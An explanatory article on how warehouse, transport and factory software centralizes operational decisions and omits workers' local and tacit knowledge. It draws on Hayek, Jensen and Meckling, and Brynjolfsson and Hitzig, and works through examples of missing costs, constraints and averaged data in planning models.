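# Loss of local tacit knowledge when software centralizes operational decisions

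## What floor workers know and what operations software decides

Operations software means the programs companies use to run warehouses, delivery fleets and factories. There are four main kinds. A warehouse management system (WMS) tracks stock and where it is stored, and assigns tasks to workers. A transport management system plans loads and routes. A manufacturing execution system (MES) releases jobs to the machines in a factory and records their progress. An enterprise resource planning system (ERP) holds the company's orders, purchases, stock and accounts, and the other systems use its data. Over several decades, companies have moved into this software many decisions that supervisors, pickers, packers, drivers and machine operators used to make. Those people often knew things about the goods, the building or the streets that were not in any database.

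### One order, from the shelf to the van

Shift managers once used paper or a spreadsheet to decide how many people would work the next day, and at which tasks. *Humans in Digitalised Logistics* (Zanoni, Alberti and colleagues, 2025) draws on 152 interviews with workers and managers at nine companies in Belgium, Poland and the United Kingdom. It reports that the larger warehouses now use a workforce planning system connected to their warehouse management or enterprise resource planning software. The system forecasts how much labor each shift and task will need, finds the gaps and matches temporary workers to them through an online portal. One British warehouse manager mentioned over 600 shift patterns at a single site, which would be hard to manage in a spreadsheet.

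The kettle arrived some days earlier, and where to store it was also a decision. Under dedicated storage, every product has its own location. Workers learn where things are, and managers can keep popular goods close to hand. This wastes space, because a location that starts full and empties before the next delivery is half empty on average. Under shared storage, any product may go into any free location. If a warehouse spreads a product over two locations and empties one before touching the other, average use of the space rises from 50% to 62.5%, and more locations raise it further. But the goods now keep changing places, so workers cannot learn where they are. Their memory of the shelves is mostly no longer useful, and a WMS has to direct each trip.

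When the order arrives, the WMS lists the items to fetch and puts them in sequence. The sequence matters because picking typically makes up about 55% of a warehouse's operating costs, and travel takes more than half of picking time. A picker with a paper list could see the next few locations and plan a route, but a handheld scanner typically shows only the next one. The computed route may well be shorter, since a picker in an aisle can see little of the building, but it may also be worse in ways the calculation leaves out. A worker at a Belgian car-parts warehouse told Zanoni and colleagues that the system "doesn't consider the weight", so that pickers end up lifting heavier loads on a route built for speed.

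Packers used to look at the goods and choose a suitable box. At Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm prescribes which items go into which box and in what sequence. Conventional algorithms of this sort focus on filling the box's volume, according to *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Packers sometimes deviate from the prescription because they have a better solution, and sometimes because they cannot or would rather not follow it exactly.

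Sorting and delivery at the American parcel carrier UPS relied heavily on memory and the knowledge of long-serving workers until the company introduced data models and smart labels in the 2000s, according to Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*. UPS built on these tools to create ORION, a routing system that produces an optimized route every day for each of 55,000 drivers in the United States, according to *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*. The business school Drexel LeBow says the benefit is that drivers can focus on safety and customers "rather than making every routing decision".

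A factory job takes a similar path. When a customer orders 200 steel brackets, the ERP creates a production order with a due date. The MES assigns the job to a machine and places it in that machine's queue by a rule such as earliest due date first or fewest tool changes. It also displays the work instructions and records the start, the finish and the scrap. In a shop without such a system, a foreman sequences the jobs, usually on a board, and may hold one back because one of the lathes drifts out of tolerance on hot afternoons.

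Physical automation has lagged behind. All the warehouses that Zanoni and colleagues studied had a WMS, but only four had equipment that brings goods to a worker at a fixed station, and three had robots. People still do much of the walking, lifting and driving. The head of a Belgian technology supplier told the researchers that automation "is meant to remove knowledge-dependence from warehousing", and that operators in the past "needed to know the products". Suppliers have a commercial interest in saying this, but a worker at a British retailer gave a similar account, though less enthusiastically. A Polish consultant said the necessary training was an hour with the device and a tour of the building. This benefits employers because more people can do the job. Workers can still know useful things that managers do not. A warehouse manager in Poland relied on them to report flaws in the process,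 because managers do not spend eight hours a day inside it.

### The planning model

Operations software computes its instructions from a planning model, which has three parts. For a delivery route they might be:

- the objective, or the quantity to make as small or as large as possible: keep total route time to a minimum;
- the constraints, or the conditions that any acceptable plan must meet: the parcels fit in the van, and those with a promised time window arrive within it;
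- the data, or the facts and estimates that go into the calculation: the transit time in seconds between every two stops.

The stops are numbered in the order the driver visits them, with the depot as 0, and t(a,b) is the transit time from stop a to stop b. If the time spent at each door is fixed and the driver never has to wait for a delivery window to open, the software searches for the order that minimizes t(0,1) + t(1,2) + … + t(n−1,n). The parcels' total volume must not exceed the van's capacity, and the driver must arrive at each stop that has a window within that window.

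*2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) presents data on 9,184 routes that Amazon's drivers covered in five American metropolitan areas in 2018. In the larger part of the dataset, the average route took about eight hours and had 148 stops and about 239 parcels, about 19 of them with time windows. There are more than 10^250 possible orders for 148 stops, too many for any computer to try, so planning software normally uses a good route that it can find quickly.

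A driver's knowledge can change the computed route only if someone has put it into the objective, the constraints or the data. According to Merchán and colleagues, the things that experienced drivers weigh without spelling them out include efficiency, convenience and safety. A model that minimizes total route time has no term for convenience or safety. A model can also leave out facts that are already on file. The weight of a brake disc may well be in the Belgian warehouse's product database, but it will not affect the picking route unless the objective or a constraint refers to it.

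### Local knowledge and tacit knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued against central planning of whole economies. He wrote that if a planner has all the relevant information, a settled set of preferences and complete knowledge of the available means, the problem that remains is "purely one of logic". Routing software is in a similar position once it has its objective, constraints and data. Hayek objected that nobody ever has the data in one place, because they are scattered in incomplete and often contradictory pieces in the heads of separate people.

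Hayek called the neglected part "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples are a machine that is not fully used, surplus stock that could keep a business going through an interruption in supplies, and a cargo ship about to sail half empty. Such knowledge of one place and time is local knowledge, whether or not anyone can put it into words. Hayek thought it mattered because circumstances change. Nobody needs a new decision while everything goes to plan, but goods keep flowing only because people make new arrangements every day. For example, when one supplier fails to deliver, another steps in at once.

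A modern WMS records the location, quantity, batch and expiry date of the goods on each shelf, so the center now has in full detail much of what Hayek thought must stay local. He held that a central authority would have to work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location and quality. The center still lacks whatever nobody scans or types in. Hayek also granted that the "man on the spot" cannot decide well on local facts alone, because he needs to fit his decisions into the larger pattern. In a market, prices give him the information to do that. A picker has no prices to go by and gets instructions from the WMS instead.

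Tacit knowledge is a different idea. It is knowledge that a person acts on but cannot fully put into words. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." People can recognize a familiar face among thousands, for example, but cannot say how. Cyclists stay upright by steering into a curve whose sharpness, for a given angle of imbalance, is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Polanyi worked out this rule in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). Cyclists follow it without knowing it, and learning the formula would not teach anyone to ride.

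Local knowledge and tacit knowledge are different, though writers often treat them as the same. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025), which builds a formal model of centralization on Hayek's argument, describes AI as codifying local knowledge that used to be tacit. Codification means turning what people know into rules, data or model weights that a company can store and copy. Some local knowledge is tacit, but Hayek's shipper could describe the half-empty hold in one sentence, and the difficulty is getting that information to the right person before the ship sails. Tacit knowledge need not be local either, since a forklift driver's feel for a badly balanced load is just as useful in another warehouse.

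### Three reasons why knowledge does not reach the center

Some knowledge stays on the floor because nobody can put it into words. A forklift driver slows down for a pallet that is about to shift, but probably can't explain clearly what gave it away. A questionnaire or a new database field would capture little of this knowledge. The company can leave the decision with the driver, or it can record what skilled workers do and train a model on those records. Amazon tried the second approach for delivery routes in 2021, with a public competition in which entrants' models had to learn from the sequences drivers had followed.

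Other knowledge would be easy to state, but nobody has recorded it. A regular driver, for example, knows where a van can stop safely near a given address. According to an interview in MIT's *3 Questions*, route planners traditionally had to estimate such things, and planning tools often made blanket assumptions because no data existed for the individual stop. This gap is comparatively simple to fix, because it takes only a database field and a reason for drivers to fill it in and keep it current.

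Other knowledge enters the records too late to use. A picker finds the last carton crushed, or a driver turns into a street that roadworks have closed since the morning. Amazon Science's *Winning Last Mile Challenge team addresses problem of combining mathematical routes* lists road blockages, congestion and parking as things drivers learn about in real time. Drivers' reports may improve tomorrow's plan, but the van is already out on its route. Either the software must receive the report and recompute within minutes, or the person on the spot needs the authority to act. Hayek argued for decentralization so that local knowledge would be "promptly used".

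The same subject can fall under more than one of these headings. A driver could have written down the usual parking place at an address last year, but not whether a skip would be standing in it this morning. A company that builds a database of parking places will know where drivers usually park, but it still won't know about the skip.

### Override, workaround and enforcement

A decision right is the authority to make a given decision and have it stand. When a warehouse management system (WMS) sets the order in which items are picked, that right passes from the picker to whoever configures the WMS, who may not work in the building. At one Belgian warehouse, an outside firm develops and maintains the system, and the manager told Zanoni and colleagues that it was "a black box for us".

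People on the floor can still depart from the software's instructions through overrides and workarounds. An override openly replaces an instruction with a worker's or manager's own decision, as when a dispatcher moves a hospital delivery to the top of the route in the system, under their own name. A workaround is an informal practice that gets the work done despite the software, often without the software recording it. For example, under shared storage, the WMS may direct a picker to the far side of the building for an item that is also stored a few steps away. If the picker takes the nearer one and confirms the original task, the customer gets the right goods, but the stock records are now wrong for both locations. The dispatcher's change leaves a record that somebody could use to improve the model, while the picker's leaves only an unexplained error in the count.

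Enforcement means configuring a system, or the rules around it, so that nobody can override its instructions. A scanner enforces the picking sequence if it withholds the next task until the worker has scanned the prescribed shelf. Enforcement can bind managers too. A union representative at a British retailer told Zanoni and colleagues that two weeks of underperformance triggered an automatic email, which the manager had to forward and which could lead to dismissal. Managers there had previously been able to take a worker's circumstances into account. The researchers found no other such case. Workers can still get around an enforced instruction if they can satisfy the scanner while doing something else.

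When software takes over a decision without the workers' knowledge behind it, the operation sometimes loses very little, because that knowledge was out of date or mattered less than information about the whole building. The loss can also be large and go unnoticed for years if people on the floor keep correcting bad instructions and nobody records the corrections.

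## Why firms centralize decisions, and what they give up

Companies generally want the person or program that makes a decision to have the relevant knowledge. They can move the knowledge to whoever holds the decision right, as a warehouse does when its scanners report every carton to the WMS. Or they can move the decision right to whoever has the knowledge, as a delivery firm does when it lets drivers plan their own routes. Jensen and Meckling (1992) pointed out in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* that designers of information systems had given much attention to moving knowledge, while researchers in economics and management had said little about moving decision rights.

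### The cost of moving knowledge

Jensen and Meckling call knowledge "specific" if it is expensive to transfer and "general" if it is cheap to transfer, with a continuum between the two. Prices and quantities are general. Knowledge of one machine's quirks is specific, and so is knowledge of physics, although physics is neither local nor particularly tacit. Transfer means that the recipient understands the knowledge well enough to act on it. Buying a physics textbook does not achieve this, and students pay thousands of dollars for help learning the contents. Transfer also takes time, and the opportunity to use the knowledge may pass before the recipient understands it.

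A fact often looks easy to transfer once everyone knows that it mattered. Suppose a van cannot get through a customer's gate. One line in a database would have prevented the wasted trip, but nobody knew in advance that this gate would cause trouble. The company would have had to record the gates, steps, dogs and low branches at every address, and it would never have used most of that information. For Jensen and Meckling, the relevant cost is the expected cost of transferring all these facts, including the ones that turn out to be useless.

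The person who knows the local conditions may want something different from what the company wants. A store manager may understand local demand very well and still order too much, because empty shelves bring complaints and the unsold stock comes out of another department's budget. Jensen and Meckling imagine moving the right to make a decision down the hierarchy one level at a time, starting from the chief executive. The cost of poor information falls as the decision gets closer to the people who know, and the cost of conflicting aims rises. The best level is the one where moving the decision another step down would add as much to the second cost as it saves on the first. Even there, the company will make some bad decisions out of ignorance and others because of conflicting aims. Centralizing a decision can therefore be the right choice even when it means ignoring something workers know.

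In a market, decision rights tend to go to the people with the relevant knowledge, because someone who can make better use of an asset will usually offer more for it. This does not happen inside a company, where a machine operator may have the right to run and maintain a machine but cannot sell it and keep the money. Managers have to assign decision rights themselves, and they may have a poor idea of who knows what.

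### A model of the gain from coordination

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model this choice formally, with a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafes. Under central ownership headquarters owns both cafes, and under local ownership each manager owns one. The owner of a cafe controls how it is used. Each party first decides how much effort to put into something that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighborhood likes to eat. All three then produce together and divide the proceeds. Each party supplies all of its own effort but gets only part of the resulting gain, so all three tend to invest too little. An arrangement that gives everyone a stronger incentive to invest will therefore produce a larger surplus.

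The parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party its average contribution across all the orders in which the parties could join the business. Three parties can join in six orders. In three of these, a given manager arrives before headquarters and works alone, because in the model managers cannot work together without headquarters. In one, the manager joins when only headquarters is there, and in the other two the manager arrives last. A manager's incentive to invest therefore has a weight of 1/2 on working alone, 1/6 on working with headquarters and 1/3 on working with everyone. The last part is the same under both kinds of ownership, so only the first two affect the comparison.

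Let v be the value of a little more effort by a manager who works with headquarters and has only their own cafe to use. Two numbers then describe the business:

- λ, the coordination gain, is at least 1. If headquarters controls both cafes and can run them together, the same effort is worth λv.
- α, local autonomy, lies between 0 and 1. If the manager has the cafe but works without headquarters, the effort is worth αv.

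Under central ownership, a manager working alone has no cafe and produces nothing, so the part of the incentive that matters is λv/6. Under local ownership it is v/6 + αv/2. Multiplying both by 6/v shows that managers have the stronger incentive under central ownership if λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns the cafes, so if this inequality holds, everyone invests more under central ownership, and central ownership is better. For example, when α is 0.4, λ has to exceed 2.2, which means that running the cafes together must more than double the value of a manager's effort.

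The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If λ is only 1.5, managers invest less under central ownership, but headquarters still invests more, and its investment may be valuable enough to offset the drop in theirs.

### When knowledge cannot move, or headquarters cannot process it

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add local knowledge, and assume that a cafe is worth nothing to anyone who lacks the knowledge that goes with it. If only the local manager can hold that knowledge, headquarters gains nothing from owning the second cafe while its manager is absent, so the coordination gain λ drops out of the comparison. A manager's incentive is v/6 under central ownership and v/6 + αv/2 under local ownership, while headquarters' incentive is the same either way. Local ownership is therefore better as long as managers can achieve anything on their own. This result is the model's version of Hayek's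 argument. If AI codifies the knowledge, so that headquarters can own it along with the cafe, the earlier condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

Headquarters may also have all the knowledge but be unable to work through it in time. In a version with N managers, headquarters can process the information from only K of the N local businesses when it makes its decisions, and only those K benefit from coordination. If all the managers are alike, central ownership wins if

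λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)).

With two managers and K = 2, this reduces to 1 + 3α. For a chain with 100 sites and α = 0.4, the second factor is 1 + 0.4 × 101/99, or about 1.41. The threshold for λ is then about 7.0 if headquarters can process 20 sites and about 1.4 if it can process all 100. A chain with a coordination gain of 2 would meet the condition if headquarters could process at least 71 sites. This condition too is only sufficient, so a chain below the threshold might still do better under central ownership.

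Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to favor centralization by codifying local knowledge and by raising K, since AI systems can read much more of a company's records at once than any manager can. They also argue that some decisions may stay local, because models trained on past data can fail in rare situations and some decisions must be made faster than a signal can reach the center and return. Local decisions may also have an advantage in turbulent periods, when reacting quickly to local information is worth more.

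### Partial transfer and bad instructions

The model treats knowledge as either transferable or not. Most systems in warehouses, factories and delivery fleets have some of the relevant local knowledge but not all of it. A routing program may have the addresses, delivery windows and average transit times, but no record that one underpass floods after heavy rain. It will still produce a route, and usually a good one. Jensen and Meckling's continuum of transfer costs describes this better than a yes-or-no assumption.

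A company could apply the model to one decision at a time, centralizing stock levels while leaving parking to the driver. But many decisions require both central and local knowledge. The order of a driver's stops, for example, depends on distances, which headquarters knows, and on where the van can wait, which it may not know. Headquarters may also collect only the knowledge that is easy to record, believe it has everything, and centralize decisions that, according to the model, should stay with local managers.

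The model also leaves out bad instructions. It assumes that all the parties eventually produce together using all the available knowledge, whoever owns the assets, so central ownership does harm only by weakening people's incentive to invest, for instance in learning about their own site. Sending a driver to a flooded underpass is a cost of poor information in Jensen and Meckling's sense, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's formulas do not include it. The model's focus on ownership also suits warehouses poorly. A cafe owner who falls out with the franchise still has the cafe, whereas a picker owns no part of the building, however much discretion the WMS allows. The thresholds help show whether a change in technology favors central or local ownership, but not whether a warehouse's pickers should be able to override the WMS. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also do not estimate λ, α or K for any actual company.

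### Headquarters has tacit knowledge too

In the model, local managers start out with the knowledge that AI makes transferable. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's work, the economist Goldfarb replies that tacit knowledge is often held at headquarters. In a franchise chain, head office has the skill in marketing and supply chains, while a manual already sets out many of the franchisees' decisions. AI might then spread knowledge outward from headquarters, so that the owner of a single restaurant could forecast demand, manage stock and analyze customers' habits without a large company's resources.

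Goldfarb also argues that coordination does not require a single owner. On Shopify and Amazon's marketplace, the platform supplies tools for logistics, payments and analytics, while sellers still make their own business decisions. All this depends on AI being widely available, which Goldfarb thinks is likely because personal computers, the internet and mobile phones all became cheap and common.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that sharing headquarters' knowledge with local sites could make local control possible where it was not before, but they maintain that central control will still be more attractive where λ is high and α is low. The platforms Goldfarb describes are a fair answer to this for shops and restaurants, because their owners already have the right to act on a better forecast. The argument is weaker for employees. A picker whose handset showed every order in the building could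 plan a better route, but would still need permission to follow it.

### Retail chains

Mrs. Fields Cookies was an early and unusually thorough case of centralization. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Mrs. Fields Shares a Recipe*, the company had 350 stores, all company-owned, and a computer system that tracked each store's daily sales and staffing. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write that its software used forecasts of customer traffic to tell each store when to mix dough and bake, which varieties to promote, whether to call in extra staff and even when to hand out free samples. They quote the co-founder, Debbi Fields: "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan."

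This example fits their model only partly. A batch of cookies in one town has little to do with a batch in another, so the coordination gain was probably small. Headquarters could instead offer its own experience of running cookie stores, applied hour by hour to figures that each store sent in. This knowledge reached the stores, much as Goldfarb suggests it could, but it arrived as instructions, and decision rights moved from the stores to headquarters. The company began franchising in 1990, and Debbi Fields sold it to private investors in 1993, which Smith (2004), in *Mrs. Fields' Cookies*, attributes to an economic downturn. Smith does not connect either event to the software, so the company's later history is weak evidence for or against the system.

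Walmart is a better example of gains from coordination. In 1987 it began to link its stores to headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, through a private satellite network that showed headquarters each product's sales live. By 1991 it had added Retail Link, a system that generated replenishment orders for each store and shared the data with suppliers. Managers at headquarters, each responsible for a category of goods, decided what every store would stock and in what quantity, and negotiated directly with manufacturers. A buyer for the whole chain has more bargaining power than a store manager, and stock is easier to plan when someone can see all the stores at once.

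The department store chain J.C. Penney also invested in satellite communications in the 1980s, but used them to decentralize. Jensen and Meckling report that its buyers in New York showed goods to store managers over closed-circuit television, and the managers then chose what to stock based on local tastes and fashions. Headquarters had previously made many of those choices because only its buyers could see what was on offer. Walmart, by contrast, used its satellites to send sales figures to headquarters. Jensen and Meckling conclude that better information technology can lead firms to centralize or decentralize decisions, depending on whose knowledge it makes easier to transfer.

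These accounts describe what the chains did, but not what the stores would have sold if the decisions had stayed where they were. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite broader figures on the growth of large firms. For instance, the four largest American retailers raised their share of sales from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. This fits the model's prediction of larger companies, but it is weak evidence of who decides what within them, because a chain with a large market share can still let its store managers choose the stock, as Penney did.

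### Factories

The best evidence that software can decentralize decisions comes from manufacturing. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014) separates two effects of computers, which make it easier to look up information and easier to ask somebody else. The study builds on the theory of "management by exception", in which people lower down handle common problems and pass rare ones up. Easier access to information makes it worthwhile to let them solve more problems themselves, while easier communication lets them know less and refer more to their superiors. For example, a nurse can now diagnose many complaints that once required a doctor, while ambassadors, who used to make decisions about war and peace, now take directions from home.

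Bloom and colleagues' 2013 working-paper version uses telephone interviews with plant managers in the United States and seven European countries, conducted in the summer of 2006. The researchers matched the answers from about 1,000 firms with data on the firms' software. They measured a plant manager's autonomy by how much the manager could invest without approval from headquarters, and by who decided on hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. Plant managers had about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy in firms with enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, and less autonomy, by about the same amount, in firms with an internal communication network. The comparison controlled for the firm's size, industry, country, workers' education and other factors.

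Firms that gave their plant managers more freedom might have been more inclined to buy ERP software. To account for this, the researchers used each firm's distance from Walldorf, Germany, the home of SAP, the first major ERP vendor. Firms closer to Walldorf were more likely to have ERP, for reasons that probably had little to do with how much authority their managers held. In continental European firms, this method also linked ERP to more autonomy for plant managers. The estimated effect was much larger than in the simple comparison, so its direction is more convincing than its size.

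This is evidence against the idea that planning software always centralizes decisions, but most of it concerns managers. An ERP system that lets a plant manager approve a new lathe without asking headquarters may also feed a manufacturing execution system that decides which job the operator runs next. The survey also asked whether workers set their own pace and divided tasks among themselves. They had more control over these decisions in plants with computer-aided design and manufacturing software, which helps them solve production problems without a supervisor. But workers mostly set the pace of work in only about 11% of cases.

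Predictive software seems to go with less local autonomy. *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, by the accounting researchers Labro, Lang and Omartian, compared more than 25,000 American manufacturing plants in 2010 and 2015. Where headquarters decided which data a plant should gather, it also tended to delegate fewer decisions. This is a correlation, and headquarters that like to keep control may also like to collect data. Stable industries were among the heaviest users of predictive analytics. Past data should be a better guide in those industries, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig would expect local knowledge to matter less there.

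### A retailer whose algorithm outgrew its departments

Companies also divide up decisions because one person can only deal with so many. In *The Algorithm and the Org Chart* (2024), Valentine, Pratt and colleagues describe how this happened at a large online clothing retailer they call AlgoCo. One of the researchers spent ten months there as an unpaid program manager and went back a year later. AlgoCo split its purchases among teams and then among individual buyers. In a typical example, the men's team would have 100,000 items to buy for a quarter, and each of its five buyers would choose the styles for 20,000. When plus-size tops became too much for one buyer, the company split the job between woven tops and knitwear without anyone discussing whether this would change what it stocked.

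The company's data scientists then built an algorithm to recommend styles and quantities to each buyer. A buyer chose a measure to maximize, such as the "keep rate" (the share of customers sent an item who bought it), and entered constraints, such as making 10% of the items red. The algorithm produced a plan in seconds, while the earlier spreadsheet calculations had taken weeks. When the data scientists ran it for a whole team at once, it predicted better results than the individual buyers' plans combined. It could pick complementary styles that had belonged to different buyers, and styles that fell between two departments, such as masculine clothes for women.

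The data scientists proposed pooling the plus-size team's decisions. The algorithm would plan the team's whole range, and the buyers would edit its plan as a group, with roles that might change from season to season. The team's manager agreed to try it. By the end of the study, AlgoCo had not reorganized the whole department, and Valentine and colleagues expected that this might take many more years.

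The better results were predictions, and the study does not show whether customers would have kept more of the clothes. The team could jointly adopt any set of plans that the buyers could make separately, so if the other constraints stay the same, the best joint plan can never score worse than the separate plans on the algorithm's own measure.

The tool also showed buyers that requiring 10% of styles to be red lowered the predicted performance, and they learned that some of their constraints came from intuition. Adding a constraint can never raise the best score, so the tool would have predicted a lower score for any rule that changed the plan, whether the rule was a habit or a sound judgment. If a buyer knew that red was coming back into fashion before the sales history reflected it, the tool would still have predicted a lower score with the red requirement.

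## How planning models leave out what workers know

AlgoCo's buyers could type a rule about red clothes into their tool, but most people who work under operations software cannot change its planning model. When the model lacks something they know, the resulting problem depends on which part of the model is incomplete. For example, a missing cost leads to workable plans that waste money, while a missing constraint can lead to plans that nobody can carry out.

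### A cost missing from the objective

Supermarket chains commonly use software to suggest how much of each product a store should order. A typical system compares the stock with a sales forecast and is designed to keep storage costs low without letting products run out too often. Staff also have to unpack the cases and fill the shelves, which costs more on days when they are already busy.

*Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar and colleagues, 2010) examines a chain whose system left this cost out. The researchers used order, shipment and sales data for 19,417 product-store combinations across five stores. Managers could change the software's suggestions, and they consistently moved orders from busy days to earlier, quieter ones.

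Suppose the software orders 20 cases for delivery on a Saturday, when the store would have to pay overtime to shelve them. The manager moves the delivery to Thursday. This saves €3 of overtime per case and costs €0.20 per case in extra storage, so the store gains 20 × (€3 − €0.20) = €56. But because the software's objective includes storage and not overtime, it records a loss of 20 × €0.20 = €4.

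Adjusting the storage cost will not solve this problem, because as long as that cost is above zero, every case that arrives early worsens the software's total, and the software will never recommend moving any. The right number to move depends on the staff's hours. If they can shelve all but 20 of Saturday's cases without overtime, moving a 21st case costs €0.20 and saves nothing. A manager who knows the rota can stop at 20, but headquarters may ask that manager to stop changing the orders if it judges managers by the software's figures.

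The managers could also have had worse reasons for overriding the software. Jensen and Meckling's store manager, for example, orders too much because another department pays for the unsold stock. Van Donselaar and colleagues therefore examined what the managers' changes depended on. The factors included case size relative to average demand, available shelf space, uncertainty of demand and errors in the system's allowance for seasonality. Shelf space matters because goods that arrive early need somewhere to go. The researchers concluded that the managers were probably improving on the software by considering the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales from keeping products in stock, both of which it ignored. They inferred this from the pattern of orders at five stores in one chain, but carelessness alone seems unlikely to have produced such a pattern.

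The managers used their knowledge imperfectly. Van Donselaar and colleagues built an ordering method on "management coefficients" theory, which holds that experienced managers decide well on average but inconsistently, so a rule fitted to their past decisions can do better than they do. The method, fitted to the managers' changes, spread the shelving work more evenly than they had, with about the same number of days' stock. The managers had noticed a cost that the software's designers had missed, but a computer was better at accounting for it across thousands of products.

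Planning models can also leave out how store orders affect the workload at the distribution center. Ten Hagen (2022), in *Order Advancement in a Multi-Item Two-Echelon System*, studied a large Dutch retail chain where ordinary replenishment rules could make daily picking work at the distribution center vary sharply. In calculations with the chain's data, sending some orders early halved the center's capacity shortage without causing major problems in the stores. With more stock in the stores' backrooms, the reduction could reach 70%.

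### A missing constraint

Many stores have no backroom space for more stock. In an MIT master's thesis on how often a supermarket should receive deliveries, Kerslake (2005) wrote that existing methods left out this limit, the severe shortage of shelf space, and the need for deliveries to come on fixed days of the week.

A simple calculation shows what happens. A store sells D packs of coffee a day. Each delivery costs K to receive, and keeping one pack for one day costs h. If a delivery comes every T days, just as the shelf runs out, the average stock is half a delivery, and the cost per day is

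K/T + hDT/2.

The cheapest interval between deliveries is T = √(2K/(hD)). If the store sells 12 packs a day (D), a delivery costs €1.50 to receive (K) and storage costs €0.01 per pack per day (h), then T is 5 days. The software orders 60 packs every five days, which costs €0.60 a day for receiving and storage.

The shelf, however, holds only 40 packs, the store has no backroom, and the truck comes on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. When 60 packs arrive, an employee can shelve 40 and has to leave 20 in a trolley in the corridor. If the first delivery comes on a Monday, the next is due on a Saturday, when there is no truck. The best plan the store can carry out is to take coffee on all three delivery days. The largest delivery is then Friday's, with 36 packs to last until Monday, and the cost is about €0.79 a day.

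The software calculates that the impossible plan costs 19 cents a day less than the best feasible one. As with AlgoCo's tool, removing a constraint never makes the best plan look worse. A company that compares the software's predicted costs with its current costs may therefore count savings that it could achieve only by putting 60 packs on a shelf that holds 40. The software is also unlikely to stay within the missing limit by chance, because it searches for savings and can often find them by using more of something that the model treats as unlimited.

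A constraint missing from a planning model is easy to overlook while people still make the decisions, because they avoid impossible plans without saying so. A supervisor who never sends long loads down a narrow aisle leaves no record of that decision. Someone reading past plans can see that long loads always went another way, but not whether the aisle was too narrow or the route was a habit that could safely be changed.

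### Wrong or late data

A planning model may have the right objective and constraints but use the wrong numbers. A manufacturing execution system (MES), for example, schedules work using standard times entered for each job. Suppose the records allow 20 minutes to set up a machine and 40 minutes to run each job, so the MES schedules eight jobs for an eight-hour shift. But setup has taken 35 minutes since the company replaced a clamp in the spring. Each job therefore takes 15 minutes longer than planned, and the eighth finishes two hours after the shift should have ended. The operator has known about the clamp for months, but may have no way to change the standard time or may assume that the planners already know.

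Errors can do harm even if they cancel out on average. Suppose any of four machines can do a job in 60 minutes, but each machine's recorded time is equally likely to be 10 minutes too short or 10 minutes too long. The software chooses a machine with the shortest recorded time, which is 50 minutes unless all four records are too long, a one in 16 chance. On average, the plan allows only 51.25 minutes for the job, because choosing the shortest time tends to select a record that is too short. A foreman who knows which times are unrealistic can prevent much of this damage, so local knowledge is especially valuable for checking the options that the software ranks highest.

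Correct data can also arrive too late. Suppose a machine breakdown, a changed order, or some other event makes the current schedule invalid about once every four hours. If these events come at random, the chance that a schedule is still valid after t hours is e^(−t/4), or about 37% after four hours and 14% after eight. A company that computes a schedule at six in the morning and collects reports at the end of the shift will usually have people working to an invalid plan by the afternoon. Faster computers help only if someone reports a breakdown when it happens, and the operator who could report it may be busy trying to fix the machine.

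### Averages that hide the case at hand

Software no longer has to rely on the aggregate statistics that Hayek objected to, but companies still use averages where they have few observations or see no need for more detail.

Suppose a delivery company's drivers need two minutes at a house and 12 minutes at a flat in a tower block with a slow lift. One stop in ten is a flat, so the average stop takes three minutes, and the software allows that long for every stop. On one day, four vans have 100 stops each. Three deliver only to houses, and the fourth has 60 houses and 40 flats.

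| Van | Planned time at the door | Actual time at the door |
|---|---|---|
| Three vans with 100 houses each | 300 minutes each | 200 minutes each |
| One van with 60 houses and 40 flats | 300 minutes | 600 minutes |
| All four vans | 1,200 minutes | 1,200 minutes |

Three drivers each finish 100 minutes early and the fourth finishes five hours late, so the fleet's total hours match the software's estimate exactly. A manager who checks the estimates against that total will find nothing wrong with them and may conclude that the fourth driver is slow.

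Dividing addresses into narrower categories, such as houses, flats with a working lift and flats without one, leaves fewer past deliveries behind each average. If the company kept a separate average for every address, one that gets three parcels a year would not have a reliable figure for a long time. A driver may need only one visit, because the driver sees the reason for the delay. If the lift was out of order, the next visit will probably be quicker, but a porter who insists on signing for every parcel will cause the same delay again.

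An average can also be a poor basis for a decision, even if it is accurate for that location. Suppose a cafe sells either 6 or 14 pastries a day, with equal probability, and the software has it bake the average, 10. On quiet days it throws away 4, and on busy days it turns away 4 customers, so it sells an average of 8 a day. If the manager knows that the busy days are the ones with a street market, the cafe can bake 14 on those days and 6 on the others. It will still bake an average of 10 a day, but it will sell all of them. The manager's knowledge is worth 2 extra sales a day, and somebody could easily add the market's calendar to the software's data.

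### What factory schedulers do

Factory scheduling is a good test of planning models because researchers have worked on it for decades. In the textbook version, a factory has a fixed list of jobs, each job must pass through certain machines in a certain order, and the time for every step is known. The task is to find the sequence that best meets some objective, such as finishing the last job as early as possible.

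McKay, Safayeni and Buzacott (1988), in *Job-Shop Scheduling Theory*, compared scheduling theory with a preliminary field study of job shops, workshops that make many different products in small quantities. They found that the methods of operations research and AI often did not fit the changing conditions of real shops. The theory applied only where conditions were basically static and matched the model. Solving the textbook problem faster would not have helped much in the other shops, because their schedulers had a different problem to solve.

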